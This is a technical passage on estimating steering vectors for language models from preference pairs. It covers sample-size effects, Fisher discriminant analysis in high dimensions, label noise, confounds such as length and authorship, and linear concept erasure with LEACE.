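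A low $T$ means that the pairs agree on a direction, but that direction may represent something other than the behaviour. Braun computed vectors for the same behaviours with seven kinds of prompt, some of which added instructions or worked examples that encouraged the behaviour on one side of each pair and discouraged it on the other. The cosines between the resulting vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet no kind of prompt steered clearly better than the rest. When the prompts contained an instruction and stopped before the answer, ten pairs were enough for a cosine above 0.95 with the reference on most datasets, which implies $T \approx 1$. Part of that agreement probably comes from the wording of the instruction.

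Braun and colleagues also write that vectors from 200 to 500 pairs had cosines above 0.99 with one another, whereas those from 5 to 30 pairs varied widely. The 0.99 figure can't apply to independent samples of the harder behaviours, because with $T = 24$, two separate samples of 200 pairs would have a cosine of about 0.89, and two of 500 about 0.95. It may come from prompts with instructions, or from overlapping samples, since each dataset has only 1,000 pairs.

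### Why more pairs give shorter vectors

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, studied 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, from double spacing and talking like a pirate to narcissism and impersonating Marie Curie. For each behaviour, they combined five prompts that encouraged it and five that discouraged it with 20 questions, and used the difference in mean activations at layer 15 as the steering vector. With more examples, the difference in means became smaller but steering worked better. Vectors from small samples did best at low steering strengths, while those from larger samples kept improving at higher strengths before the text broke down. They plot this result only for a vegan persona.

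Bas and Novak attribute the shrinking difference to regression to the mean. The length formula gives a more specific reason. On average, the squared length of the error $e$ adds to that of the true δ, which makes $\hat\delta$ too long, but the excess shrinks as $n$ grows. With $T = 24$, a vector from 10 pairs is about 1.84 times as long as the true δ, one from 100 pairs 1.11 times, and one from 1,000 pairs 1.01 times.

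The formula also accounts for the better steering. At strength α, each vector pushes activations by about $\alpha\lVert\delta\rVert$ along the true direction, because the error averages to zero in that direction. The push in irrelevant directions is about $\alpha\lVert\delta\rVert\sqrt{T/n}$. With $T = 24$, that is 1.55 times the useful push for 10 pairs and 0.15 times for 1,000. If the irrelevant push is what damages the text, a vector from a small sample will damage it at a lower α. The exact numbers won't apply to this experiment, because examples that share a prompt are not independent.

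Bas and Novak also tested whether the separation of the two sides was related to steering success across the 50 behaviours, and found no relation (r = −0.045, p = 0.76). This seems to contradict Braun, but Braun's $d'$ divides the gap between averages by the spread, whereas Bas and Novak used a raw difference. They describe it in one place as a difference in activations and in another as a difference in trait scores. A raw gap can be large because the behaviour is distinct or because the data are noisy, so it would be a poor predictor even if $d'$ were a good one.

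Sample size also can't explain why steering worked much better for some kinds of behaviour than for others. On a scale from 0 to 100, steering scored 90.8 for personality traits and 51.4 for public figures, while prompting the same model scored 87.9 and 89.1. A vector may strengthen a tendency the model already has, but imitating Marie Curie also requires facts about her, and the facts needed vary with the question.

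### Why discriminant analysis needs more data

Fisher's direction $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ requires estimating both δ and the within-class covariance Σ. If each activation has 4,096 numbers, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries. A set of $n$ pairs gives $2n$ activations, which vary in at most $2n - 2$ independent directions once the two class averages are subtracted. With 100 pairs, the estimated variance is zero along at least 3,898 independent directions, so the estimated matrix $\hat\Sigma$ has no inverse. Even with just enough examples for an inverse to exist, directions in which the sample happened to vary little get very large weights.

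A standard repair is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the non-zero variances and ignores directions with zero variance. *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives* (Bickel and Levina, 2004) proves that Fisher's rule can then do no better than guessing. If two classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, and the number of dimensions $p$ grows faster than the number of examples, the rule's worst-case error rate approaches 50%.

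The reason is clearest when activations vary equally in all directions. The sample then determines a random subspace of $2n - 2$ dimensions, which contains on average a share $(2n-2)/p$ of the squared length of δ. For 100 pairs and 4,096 dimensions, this share is 4.8%, which corresponds to 22% of the length. Even if δ is known exactly, the separation between the classes falls to at most about 22% of its best value. For two classes three standard deviations apart, the error rate rises from 7% to at least 37%.

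Bickel and Levina found that a cruder rule, which ignores correlations and divides each coordinate of $\hat\delta$ by that coordinate's variance, does much better. If all the variances are equal, this gives the direction of $\hat\delta$. In the worst case, the rule achieves a fraction $2\sqrt{K}/(1+K)$ of the best possible separation, where $K$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. The same expression bounded the angle between $\delta$ and Fisher's direction in the previous section.

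This guarantee depends on an assumption about the class averages that lets them be estimated well in high dimensions. Fan and Fan showed that without such an assumption, the cruder rule can also do no better than guessing, because small errors in the averages add up over many coordinates. In the terms used here, $T$ grows while $n$ stays too small.

As described in the previous section, adding a constant γ to every variance gives a range of rules between Fisher's direction and the difference of means. Dobriban and Wager (2015), in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, calculated how well these rules classify when the number of dimensions is comparable to the number of examples. When activations vary equally in all directions, errors in the averages multiply the best possible separation by $1/\sqrt{1 + T/n}$, the same factor as before. Full LDA must also estimate the covariance, which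 multiplies the separation by a further $\sqrt{1 - p/2n}$. With $p = 4{,}096$, this second factor is 0.71 for 4,096 pairs and falls to zero at 2,048 pairs.

Using the covariance helps more when the measurements are strongly correlated. In simulations with 500 dimensions and 500 examples, Dobriban and Wager found that only a small positive γ allowed the classifier to benefit from strong correlations, while LDA without regularisation did poorly. As another compromise, Chen and Tang (2021), in *Classification of high-dimensional data with spiked covariance matrix structure*, estimate only the few directions with the largest variance and treat the variance in all the others as equal. This could suit activations if a few directions account for most of their variation.

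Braun's thesis contains a likely example of the problem. For the behaviours that were hardest to steer, the two sides overlapped considerably along δ but not at all along the LDA direction. Braun measured this overlap on the same 1,000 activations used to compute the LDA direction. Llama 2 7B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and a linear classifier can almost always separate 1,000 points perfectly in that many dimensions, even if the labels are random. Testing the LDA direction on new pairs would show how much of the separation holds beyond the data used to compute it.

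### Random label errors

Suppose that labellers swap "chosen" and "rejected" with the same probability ε in every pair. A swap changes $d_i$ to $-d_i$, so the average difference becomes

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\delta - \varepsilon\,\delta = (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,\delta.$$

Swapping the labels on a random fraction ε of pairs shortens δ but doesn't change its direction. The swaps add no scatter perpendicular to δ, because changing the sign of a difference doesn't change its size. The error in $\hat\delta$ therefore stays about as large while δ shrinks, and the number of pairs needed for a given cosine grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$.

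| Swapped pairs | Length of δ left | Increase in pairs needed | Pairs for a cosine of 0.9 if T = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | – | 102 |
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times | 160 |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 times | 284 |
| 25% | 50% | 4 times | 409 |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times | 2,558 |

Anderson and colleagues tested this by swapping labels in six multiple-choice datasets, each with 800 training pairs. As the derivation predicts, the vector became shorter but its direction barely changed. Steering stayed mostly effective with up to 10–20% of pairs swapped and deteriorated beyond that. Much of the deterioration comes from keeping the steering strength α at the value that suited the clean vector. With 40% of labels swapped, the same α pushes activations only a fifth as far. Anderson and colleagues note that readjusting α would make steering almost immune to this kind of error. Using 8,068 training pairs instead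 of 800 made the results less variable but didn't restore the effect, because the factor $1 - 2\varepsilon$ doesn't depend on $n$.

They also replaced the ordinary averages with a robust estimator that gives less weight to activations far from the centre of their group. This recovered most of the lost length, except at 40%. The estimator probably helps because the two sides of a multiple-choice dataset form distinct clusters, so a mislabelled activation stands out. Chosen and rejected responses in ordinary preference data overlap much more, so a swapped pair would be harder to detect.

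### How often labellers disagree

Disagreement between labellers gives a rough idea of ε. If two people make independent errors at the same rate, they agree with probability $A = (1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2$, which rearranges to

$$(1 - 2\varepsilon)^2 = 2A - 1.$$

Label noise therefore multiplies the number of pairs needed by $1/(2A-1)$, where $A$ is the rate of agreement between two judgements of the same pair. For HH-RLHF, 63% agreement implies an error rate of about 25% and 3.8 times as many pairs. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people agreed with their own earlier choices 68% of the time, which implies an error rate of 20% and 2.8 times as many pairs, but with only 75 comparisons the factor could be anywhere from about 1.7 to 7. Comparing repeated judgements also fails to detect any error that a person makes both times.

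The independence assumption may be too pessimistic for δ. People probably disagree most about pairs in which the two responses are almost equally good. If the activations for those two responses are also close together, swapping the responses subtracts little from the average, and label noise does less damage than the formula implies. Some disagreement also reflects different tastes, in which case no single label is correct.

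Label noise multiplies the number of pairs that scatter already makes necessary. Free-text responses differ in far more ways than the two answers to a multiple-choice question, so their $T$ is probably higher than in Braun's datasets. If $T$ were 100, reaching a cosine of 0.9 would take about 430 correctly labelled pairs, or 1,700 with 25% of labels swapped. With that much noise, 100 pairs, the number that PALRS used, would give a cosine of 0.45. The 260,000 pairs used to train Olmo 3 would be far more than enough by this measure.

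### Errors that depend on a property of the responses

More data can't correct label errors that are more common in some kinds of pair than in others. If $\varepsilon_i$ is the probability of a swap in pair $i$ and $\bar\varepsilon$ is its average, the expected difference is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1 - 2\varepsilon_i)\,d_i\big] = (1 - 2\bar\varepsilon)\,\delta - 2\,\text{Cov}(\varepsilon_i, d_i).$$

The last term is zero when errors are unrelated to the activation differences. Otherwise it usually turns the direction.

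Take a dataset in which the better response is longer in half of the pairs and shorter in the other half. Let $b$ be the part of the activation difference that reflects quality, and let $\ell$ be the part that reflects greater length, so that the differences are $b + \ell$ and $b - \ell$. With correct labels, length cancels and the average is $b$. Now suppose that labellers are impressed by long answers. They always label a pair correctly when the better response is longer, but choose the wrong one half of the time when it is shorter. The second group of pairs then contributes nothing on average, and the result is

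$$\tfrac{1}{2}(b + \ell) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0 = \tfrac{1}{2}b + \tfrac{1}{2}\ell.$$

The labellers got 25% of all pairs wrong. Random errors at that rate would have shortened $b$ to $\tfrac{1}{2}b$ without changing its direction. If $b$ and $\ell$ are equally long and at right angles, the biased errors rotate the direction by 45°, and steering along it lengthens answers as much as it improves them. Two labellers with the same bias may often agree with each other, so a high agreement rate doesn't rule out biased errors.

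Anderson and colleagues produced a similar effect by replacing some of the pairs for one behaviour with pairs for another. This turned the direction towards the second behaviour, and steering for the first often strengthened the second too. The robust estimator largely corrected this when the two behaviours had roughly opposite directions. It was less consistent when the directions were similar, with cosines around 0.8, and in one case it treated the correct pairs as the outliers and moved the vector closer to the injected behaviour.

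## Confounds: what else differs between chosen and rejected responses

Labellers who favour long answers shift δ towards length. This can also happen when every label is correct, because the better responses may be longer on average.

### Why every average gap enters δ

Suppose that an activation is a fixed offset plus a sum of features, as in the linear representation hypothesis:

$$a(x,y) = b + \sum_k z_k(x,y)\, f_k.$$

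Here $f_k$ is a direction of length 1 for a property such as honesty or length, and $z_k(x,y)$ is the amount of that property that the model represents in the response. Averaging over each side and subtracting gives

$$\delta = \sum_k \Delta_k f_k, \qquad \Delta_k = \mathbb{E}[z_k(x,y^+)] - \mathbb{E}[z_k(x,y^-)].$$

The offset and whatever both responses take from the prompt cancel out. Every other property contributes to δ in proportion to its average gap $\Delta_k$, whether or not the labellers had it in mind.

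For example, take two features at right angles, with a gap of 0.3 in honesty and 0.6 in length. Then $\delta = (0.3, 0.6)$, and its cosine with the honesty direction is

$$\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.6^2}} \approx 0.45.$$

A step along δ that raises honesty by 1 also raises length by 2. If the scatter among pairs is $T = 24$, as for some behaviours in the previous section, a direction estimated from 100 pairs has a cosine of about 0.40 with the honesty direction, and one estimated from a million pairs has a cosine of 0.45. The extra pairs bring the estimate closer to δ, which is the wrong direction because it also raises length.

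Features that aren't at right angles can make this better or worse. If the honesty and length directions had a cosine of −0.5, the dot product of δ with the honesty direction would be $0.3 - 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0$, so adding δ would not change a readout along the honesty direction.

Fisher's direction treats confounds differently. If the features are at right angles and vary independently within each side, with variances $\sigma_k^2$, then

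$$w \propto \sum_k \frac{\Delta_k}{\sigma_k^2}\, f_k.$$

With a variance of 1 for honesty, the result depends on how much length varies among responses on the same side:

| Variance of length | Fisher's direction (honesty, length) | Cosine with honesty |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | (0.3, 0.15) | 0.89 |
| 1 | (0.3, 0.6) | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | (0.3, 2.4) | 0.12 |

LDA therefore gives less weight to confounds that vary widely within each side, as length usually does, and more weight to those that barely vary. For example, if the chosen responses all end with an offer of further help and the rejected ones never do, LDA will weight that habit heavily because it separates the two sides cleanly.

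### Length, formatting and topic

Human labellers tend to prefer longer answers, although the length gap varies by dataset. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) examines about 155,000 human-labelled pairs, and the chosen response is shorter in 40.3% of them. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes a dataset with almost no gap, where chosen responses average 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and refusals are about equally common in both. In comparisons of medical answers, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the winning answers were systematically longer, while preference was negatively associated with the criteria that matter for safety. A δ from those comparisons might lead a model towards longer and less safe advice.

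Filtering a dataset can even reverse the gap. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* compares ways of keeping only the most useful 10% of pairs. With one of them, TracIn, the chosen response was the shorter one in 80.6% of the remaining pairs, compared with 39.9% in a random selection. The full dataset would probably give a δ that leans towards long answers, and the filtered one a δ that leans towards short ones. (The average gap could still have a different sign from these counts if a few pairs differ greatly in length.)

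Formatting also predicts preferences. For a set of creative-writing preferences, *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) lists 70 properties it treats as irrelevant to quality. Short fragmentary paragraphs, blank lines and the number of punctuation marks in dialogue were among the best predictors of the label. For jokes from a hashtag contest, one of the best predictors was whether the tweet began by mentioning the account "@midnight".

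In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared five open DPO datasets: TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and Code-Preference-Pairs. They scored every response with a separate reward model, and its scores matched the preference labels in only 70–80% of pairs in the first four. The scores matched more often in Code-Preference-Pairs, but in some of those pairs both programs do the same thing and the chosen one only adds commentary. A direction computed from such pairs is one for commenting on code, even if users of the dataset think it is one for making code work.

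Djuhera and colleagues also sorted the prompts by task. Requests for information made up 49% of UltraFeedback and 51% of HelpSteer, and mathematics made up 29% of ORPO. The chosen and rejected responses in a pair don't differ in topic, because both answer the same prompt. However, δ averages the differences within each topic, weighted by that topic's share of the data, so the mix of topics still matters. When they kept only pairs with good prompts, high-scoring chosen responses and labels that the reward model agreed with, mathematics made up 24.8% of the remaining pairs. Its share was lower in TuluDPO, the source of most of those pairs, although they give that share as 17% in one place and 5.3% in another. A δ from the filtered data would reflect more of what makes a mathematical answer good, along with any biases of the reward model.

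Contrast sets for truthfulness have similar problems. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) tried to tell true answers from false ones without seeing the questions, using six surface features such as word count, hedging and the number of negations. On TruthfulQA, the benchmark of common misconceptions that Li and colleagues used for their truthfulness vector, a simple classifier reached an AUROC of 0.715, but only 0.592 without the negation features. True answers to questions about misconceptions often begin with "No", so negation is partly a legitimate sign of truth in this dataset. On HaluEval QA, a benchmark of invented answers, the AUROC was 0.973, largely because the false answers averaged 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3.

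### Who wrote the response, and who judged it

Authorship is a particularly awkward confound because it includes all of a writer's habits. In the *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* dataset, experts wrote most of the accepted answers and several models wrote the rejected ones. The dataset's δ must therefore contain much of the difference between human and machine prose.

In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) measured the effect of tying preference more closely to which model wrote the response. They built three kinds of dataset from the same 60,000 prompts. In the first, the model to be trained, such as Llama 3.2 1B, wrote both responses, and a reward model chose between them. In the second, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B wrote one each, and the reward model chose Gemma's about 70% of the time. In the third, Gemma's response was always the chosen one.

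Huang and Goyal then used GPT-4o-mini to identify the three most prominent differences in each of 200 pairs. They counted a difference as desired if it concerned a relevant quality, such as helpfulness, and favoured the chosen response. They did the same for the differences between Llama's answers before and after DPO. The authorship gap in the table is the share of chosen responses generated by Gemma minus the share of rejected responses generated by Gemma.

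| Source of the pair | Authorship gap | Desired differences in the data | Desired differences after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama wrote both | 0 | 43% | 38% |
| Gemma and Mistral, reward model chose | 0.4 | 40% | 34% |
| Gemma always chosen | 1 | 36% | 23% |

Even in the best dataset, fewer than half of the prominent differences were desired ones. Some of the rest were differences in style, and others concerned a relevant quality but didn't favour the chosen response. Gemma also used more emojis than Mistral, and models trained on the third dataset learned to use more emojis too. The Olmo 3 pairs from the large and the small Qwen model also have an authorship gap of 1.

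Human judges' habits can have similar effects. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website where people compare answers from two models. It warns that users may be swayed by an answer's opening, length or formatting, or by how quickly it appears, though it doesn't measure these effects. Speed isn't part of the text, so it can affect δ only through text properties that correlate with it, such as brevity or the style of small, fast models.

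National differences between judges may also show up as differences in style. Researchers trained one copy of a small Qwen model on the preferences of American raters and another on those of British raters. The mean difference between the two copies' activations mostly tracked punctuation, and correlated most strongly with the number of question marks (−0.54). This direction compares two models rather than chosen and rejected responses, but it would be easy to mistake it for one that represents national values.

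### An experiment with skewed topics

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced a topic confound in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. They took ten concepts from AXBENCH, sorted the instructions into five topics and built two training sets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, while about 90% of the examples in the other came from a single topic. They computed a vector for each concept by *grand-mean centring*, which subtracts the average of all the concepts' means from that concept's mean. With only two groups, this would give half of δ. A language model rated the steered responses on AXBENCH's scale from 0 to 2.

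| Method | Score, natural mix | Score, skewed topics | Cosine with the topic direction, skewed topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand-mean centring | 0.565 | 0.306 | 0.849 |
| The same, with the known topic direction removed | – | 0.583 | 0 |
| Covariance projection | about 0.62 | 0.543 | 0.071 |

The skew cut the score for grand-mean centring by 46%. The vector's cosine with the topic direction was 0.849, so the topic accounts for 72% of the vector's squared length. Removing the topic raised the score to slightly above its level before the skew, so the vector must still have contained the concept. Increasing the steering strength can't do this, because it strengthens the topic as well.

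Covariance projection did almost as well without knowing what the topics were. For each concept $c$, it computes a matrix $S_c$ that describes how far the concept's activations spread from the grand mean in every direction. For the target concept $t$, it then forms

$$A_t = S_t - r \cdot \text{average of } S_c \text{ over the other concepts},$$

where $r$ is a constant, and keeps the directions with the largest eigenvalues of $A_t$. In these directions, activations for the target concept lie far from the grand mean, while those for other concepts mostly lie close to it. Projecting the steering vector onto these directions removes most of the topic, because texts about the other concepts vary in topic too.

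The experiment covers only ten concepts, and the fall from 0.565 to 0.306 occurred with grand-mean centring, not with the plain difference of means, δ. But δ should get worse in the same way whenever the skew affects one side more than the other.

### A vector that carried the answer label

In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026), Yuan and Vlachos found a confound that had not been introduced deliberately. They gave Llama 3.2 1B simple inferences to check. For example, "Alice is a friend of Bob" implies that Bob is a friend of Alice, so the correct answer is "entailment". "Alice is married to Bob" rules out that Alice is married to Alice, so the correct answer is "contradiction". The model answered "entailment" to almost every question, so it got nearly all of the 11,427 entailments right and all of the 4,957 contradictions wrong.

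In one experiment, researchers averaged a model's activations on the items it got right, subtracted the average for the items it got wrong, and steered with the result at layer 13 of 16. The vector pushed the model towards answering "contradiction" but did not repair its reasoning. Steering raised accuracy on contradictions from 0% to 100%, but on 500 entailments the same vector reduced accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model answered "contradiction" to 298 of them. A vector from mistakes on MNLI, a benchmark with more natural sentences, did similar damage.

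The cause is that nearly every success was an entailment and nearly every failure a contradiction, so the comparison could not separate good reasoning from the answer label. Two tests suggest that the vector mainly carried the label. On three other reasoning benchmarks, with 100 questions each, adding a constant to the label's score without changing the activations gave exactly the same accuracy as the vector. In the second test, steering only at the token where the model states its answer recovered all the contradictions, while steering only during the preceding reasoning recovered none. The second test is more convincing, because a vector that repaired the inference should have an effect during the reasoning.

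Some details don't fit this account. Yuan and Vlachos write that no steering strength fixes the contradictions without damaging the entailments, but they report 100% accuracy on the benchmark at strengths of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and 68% at 1.5, the strength they used. If those figures are right, the collapse may come partly from steering too strongly. A vector from failures to successes should also point towards entailments, yet adding it produced contradictions.

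The same fault could easily occur in preference data. In a multiple-choice dataset where option A always shows the behaviour, δ contains the difference between the letters. If every chosen response to a dangerous request begins with "I'm sorry", δ contains those words as well as whatever leads the model to decline.

### Remedies that change the texts

The most direct remedy is to write pairs that differ in only one way. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses templates, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", with 100 subjects for each concept. Almost only the last word differs, but these sentences are very unlike an assistant's answers, and a direction for the word "happy" may not produce a cheerful reply. The public contrast set of concise and verbose answers is closer to real use. *Public LLM Datasets on Hugging Face* also lists 1,000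 pairs of formal and informal answers and 1,059 of positive and negative ones. Correctness is harder to isolate, because a pair of right and wrong solutions that differ by a single digit shows only one kind of mistake.

A language model can also rewrite existing responses. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) prompts a model to write a vague version of an answer, then a precise version of about the same length that goes deeper into one aspect instead of touching on many. If the same model writes both versions, this also removes the authorship gap. However, the pair no longer reflects anyone's actual choice, and the rewriting model may introduce new differences.

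When there are several responses to each prompt, another option is to choose pairs that are already similar. Huang and Goyal generated five responses per model and picked the pair with the largest difference in reward relative to the differences in wording and in probability under the model. For the Gemma and Mistral pairs, this reduced the number of token edits between the two responses from 542 to 458 or 374, depending on the model being trained. But the share of desired differences rose only from 40% to 41–43%. Choosing pairs by similarity alone worked poorly for Llama 2. The trained model's win rate on a chat benchmark was 14.8%, compared with 22.4% when the reward was also used and 12.6% before training. Huang and Goyal tested this on DPO, but a pair with no difference in quality contributes nothing useful to δ either.

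Deleting pairs can balance a dataset without any new text. Namjoo and colleagues repeatedly removed the pair that contributed most to the surface differences between correct and incorrect answers in TruthfulQA, until their classifier could hardly tell the two apart. They then restored any pairs that didn't raise the classifier's AUROC above their threshold. This left 476 of 790 pairs and an AUROC of 0.528.

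Losing 40% of the pairs would reduce precision only slightly. With $T = 24$, the cosine between the estimated and true δ would fall from 0.985 to 0.976. The more important limitations are that this procedure balances only the features on the list and that it changes which questions remain. It may remove questions for which "No" is the right answer. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* points out that controlling for length or topic means measuring a different preference from the original one.

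### Remedies that change the direction

If one knows the direction $u$ of a confound, one can remove it from δ and leave the dataset alone:

$$\delta' = \delta - u\,(u^\top\delta).$$

In the example with honesty and length, this gives the honesty direction exactly. One could estimate $u$ with a difference of means from pairs that differ only in length. An imperfect estimate removes less of the length component than one might expect. If the estimate has a cosine of 0.9 with the true length direction and is orthogonal to the honesty direction, $\delta'$ has a cosine of only about 0.75 with honesty.

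When the two features overlap, removing one also removes part of the other. If honesty and length had a cosine of 0.5, removing length with a perfect $u$ would leave a direction with a cosine of 0.87 to honesty. Similarly, *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* notes that its own linear corrections also remove quality differences that correlate with a confound.

Covariance projection doesn't require a list of confounds, but it does require other concepts, which a preference dataset lacks. With only a chosen and a rejected class, the grand mean is halfway between them, and each $S$ equals that class's covariance plus $\tfrac14\delta\delta^\top$. With $r = 1$, the last terms cancel:

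$$A = \Sigma_+ - \Sigma_-.$$

The difference between the averages then doesn't affect which directions are kept. If both sides have the same covariance, $A$ is zero and there is nothing to choose from. Someone with preference data would therefore have to add contrast sets for other behaviours. Xenos and colleagues found that five to ten extra concepts provide most of the benefit. The method can also keep a confound that only the target has. If GPT-4o wrote the examples of one concept and people wrote all the others, GPT-4o's habits could look like part of that concept.

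Sparse autoencoders can help find confounds when nobody knows which ones to look for. Hiramatsu and colleagues computed an "unsafe" direction from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with safety ratings, by comparing the most unsafe responses with safe ones. The two groups could answer different prompts, so differences in topic didn't cancel out. They then trained a small autoencoder with 16 features on differences between individual activations from the two groups. Many of the features they kept corresponded to topics, including computer intrusion, explosives, human trafficking and disinformation. At one layer of Qwen2.5 7B, the "unsafe" direction mostly represented cyberattacks, so using it there to measure how unsafe a text is would largely have measured how much the text has to do with hacking.

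This kind of decomposition finds confounds, but people must still decide which features to remove. A language model names the features by comparing steered and unsteered texts, but the right choice isn't always obvious. Among the SAE features that best separate preferred from dispreferred answers to TruthfulQA, *SparseRM* (2025) lists one for untrue remarks, which seems relevant, and one for concluding statements, which probably isn't. A third, for negation or disagreement, could represent correcting a misconception or just the word "not".

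### What to check before naming a direction

Adding δ could raise a model's honesty score just by making its answers longer, because the judge may prefer long answers or long answers may have more room for caveats. If δ is an honesty direction, the gain should persist when one compares steered and unsteered answers of similar length. It should also exceed the gain from changing only the confound, for instance by asking the model for longer answers. Yuan and Vlachos ran a control of this kind by adding a constant to the label's score, and their vector did no better than the constant.

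Pairs in which the behaviour and the confound point in opposite directions are especially informative. For example, if the honest answer is shorter, the differences might be 0.3 in honesty and −0.6 in length. The dot product of these differences with $\delta = (0.3, 0.6)$ is $0.09 - 0.36 = -0.27$, so δ ranks the dishonest answer higher, whereas a true honesty direction would rank the honest answer higher. *Public LLM Datasets on Hugging Face* includes 131 such pairs for truthfulness, in which the surface cues are the reverse of those in TruthfulQA.

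Another useful check is to steer on tasks that the model already does well, as Yuan and Vlachos did with the entailments. They recommend reporting how often the model gives each answer before and after steering, and the cosine similarity between the steering vector and the output vectors of the answer labels. A vector that improves reasoning shouldn't make one answer more common regardless of the question.

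Shuffling the labels, a common control, can give misleading results. When Yuan and Vlachos randomly reassigned items to the "right" and "wrong" groups, the resulting vector still turned every "entailment" into "contradiction". This is probably because activations varied mostly along the label direction, so the random difference between the groups also lay mostly along it. The shuffled vector would have been very short, but rescaling it to a standard length hid this. Comparing the lengths of the real and shuffled vectors before rescaling makes the control more useful.

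None of these checks rules out a confound that nobody has thought of, so it also helps to recompute δ using data from a different source. For Huang and Goyal's Gemma and Mistral pairs, one could use pairs in which Gemma wrote both responses. If the new direction differs a lot from the original, the original probably reflects, in part, Gemma's writing style.

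## Erasing a behaviour and checking that it is gone

Steering with a negative multiple of δ weakens a behaviour, but a developer may want to remove it altogether. After such an edit, the developer might claim that no linear classifier can detect the behaviour in the activations, that the model no longer shows it, or that the edit has revealed where in the model it comes from. Each claim needs its own evidence, and only the first is supported by a theorem.

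### What linear erasure requires

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that two classes have the same mean activation if and only if no linear classifier can reach a lower average loss than a constant guess under any convex loss.

If the means coincide, the averaging argument behind Belrose's steering theorems shows that no linear classifier can do better than a constant. For the converse, start from the best constant guess and ask whether giving the activations a small weight would help. Let $z$ be 1 for chosen responses and 0 for rejected ones, and let $p$ be the share of chosen responses. With the usual logistic loss, the gradient with respect to the weights is

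$$\mathbb{E}[(p - z)\,h] = -p(1-p)\,\delta.$$

Unless δ is zero, a small step along δ therefore lowers the loss.

An edit of the form $h' = Ph + b$ changes the mean difference from δ to $P\delta$, so it erases the concept linearly exactly when $P\delta = 0$. It must neutralise δ, and removing the direction that classifies best is not enough. In the two-axis example from the section on discriminant analysis, Σ has variances 4 and 0.25, $\delta = (2, 1)$, and Fisher's direction is $w = (0.5, 4)$. Projecting out $w$ leaves a mean difference of

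$$\delta - w\,\frac{w^\top\delta}{w^\top w} = (2, 1) - \frac{5}{16.25}\,(0.5, 4) \approx (1.85, -0.23),$$

which is 83% as long as δ. A new classifier would have an error rate of 32%, compared with 13% before the edit and 50% for guessing. Projecting out δ leaves no mean difference at all.

The theorem concerns single responses, but a similar result holds for preference pairs. A linear reward model scores each response by $v^\top h$ and is trained with the loss $-\log\sigma(v^\top(h^+ - h^-))$. After erasure, the average of $h^+ - h^-$ is zero. Because the loss is convex, its average can't fall below $-\log\sigma(0) = \log 2$, the loss from guessing.

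### The smallest edit that erases a concept

Many matrices satisfy $P\delta = 0$, including the zero matrix, which would delete everything else too. Belrose and colleagues therefore looked for the edit that changes activations least, measured by the average squared distance between $h'$ and $h$.

Let $A = I - P$ be what the edit subtracts, so that the condition becomes $A\delta = \delta$. Let μ be the mean of all activations and $\Sigma_x$ their covariance over both classes together. If $b$ keeps the overall mean at μ, the average squared change is $\text{tr}(A\Sigma_x A^\top)$. Minimising this under the condition, with Lagrange multipliers, gives $A\Sigma_x = \lambda\delta^\top$ for some vector λ, and so $A = \lambda\delta^\top\Sigma_x^{-1}$. The condition then requires $\lambda = \delta/(\delta^\top\Sigma_x^{-1}\delta)$. The result is

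$$h' = h - \delta\,\frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}.$$

The within-class covariance Σ can replace $\Sigma_x$ here because $\Sigma_x^{-1}\delta$ is a scalar multiple of $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, and the scalar cancels. Belrose and colleagues call this edit least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE. It uses the filter (Fisher's direction) to measure how much of the concept an activation contains, then subtracts that amount along the pattern (δ).

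Take a chosen response with the activation $(3, 0.5)$. The average chosen response is at $(1, 0.5)$, so the extra 2 on the first axis probably comes from something else, such as the topic. Projection subtracts $1.3\,\delta$ and leaves $(0.4, -0.8)$. LEACE gives the noisy first axis little weight, subtracts only $0.7\,\delta$ and leaves $(1.6, -0.2)$. With equally many chosen and rejected responses, the averages are:

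| Edit | Mean difference left | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|
| Projecting out $w$ | (1.85, −0.23) | 0.69 |
| Projecting out δ | (0, 0) | 4.5 |
| LEACE | (0, 0) | 2.25 |

LEACE needs a covariance matrix, which is much harder to estimate than δ. But replacing $\Sigma^{-1}$ in the formula with almost any other matrix still gives $P\delta = 0$, so errors in the covariance make the edit larger than necessary but don't prevent the erasure. Errors in δ do leave part of the concept behind. Estimating the covariance requires no labels, so general text can be used instead of scarce preference pairs. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *MidSteer*, used 50,000 prompts, although in a test on Llama 2 7B the results changed little beyond 5,000.

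Gaintseva and colleagues also prove that ordinary projection is the same as LEACE when activations have a mean of zero and equal variance in every direction. Real activations usually have neither property. In the egg example from the first section, projection set the component along δ to zero, which happened to be close to the rambling side. LEACE sets the average component to 2.3, halfway between the two groups.

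### Erasure with known labels

An even smaller edit is possible if one knows the label of each activation. EleutherAI describes this version, called oracle LEACE, which for two classes is

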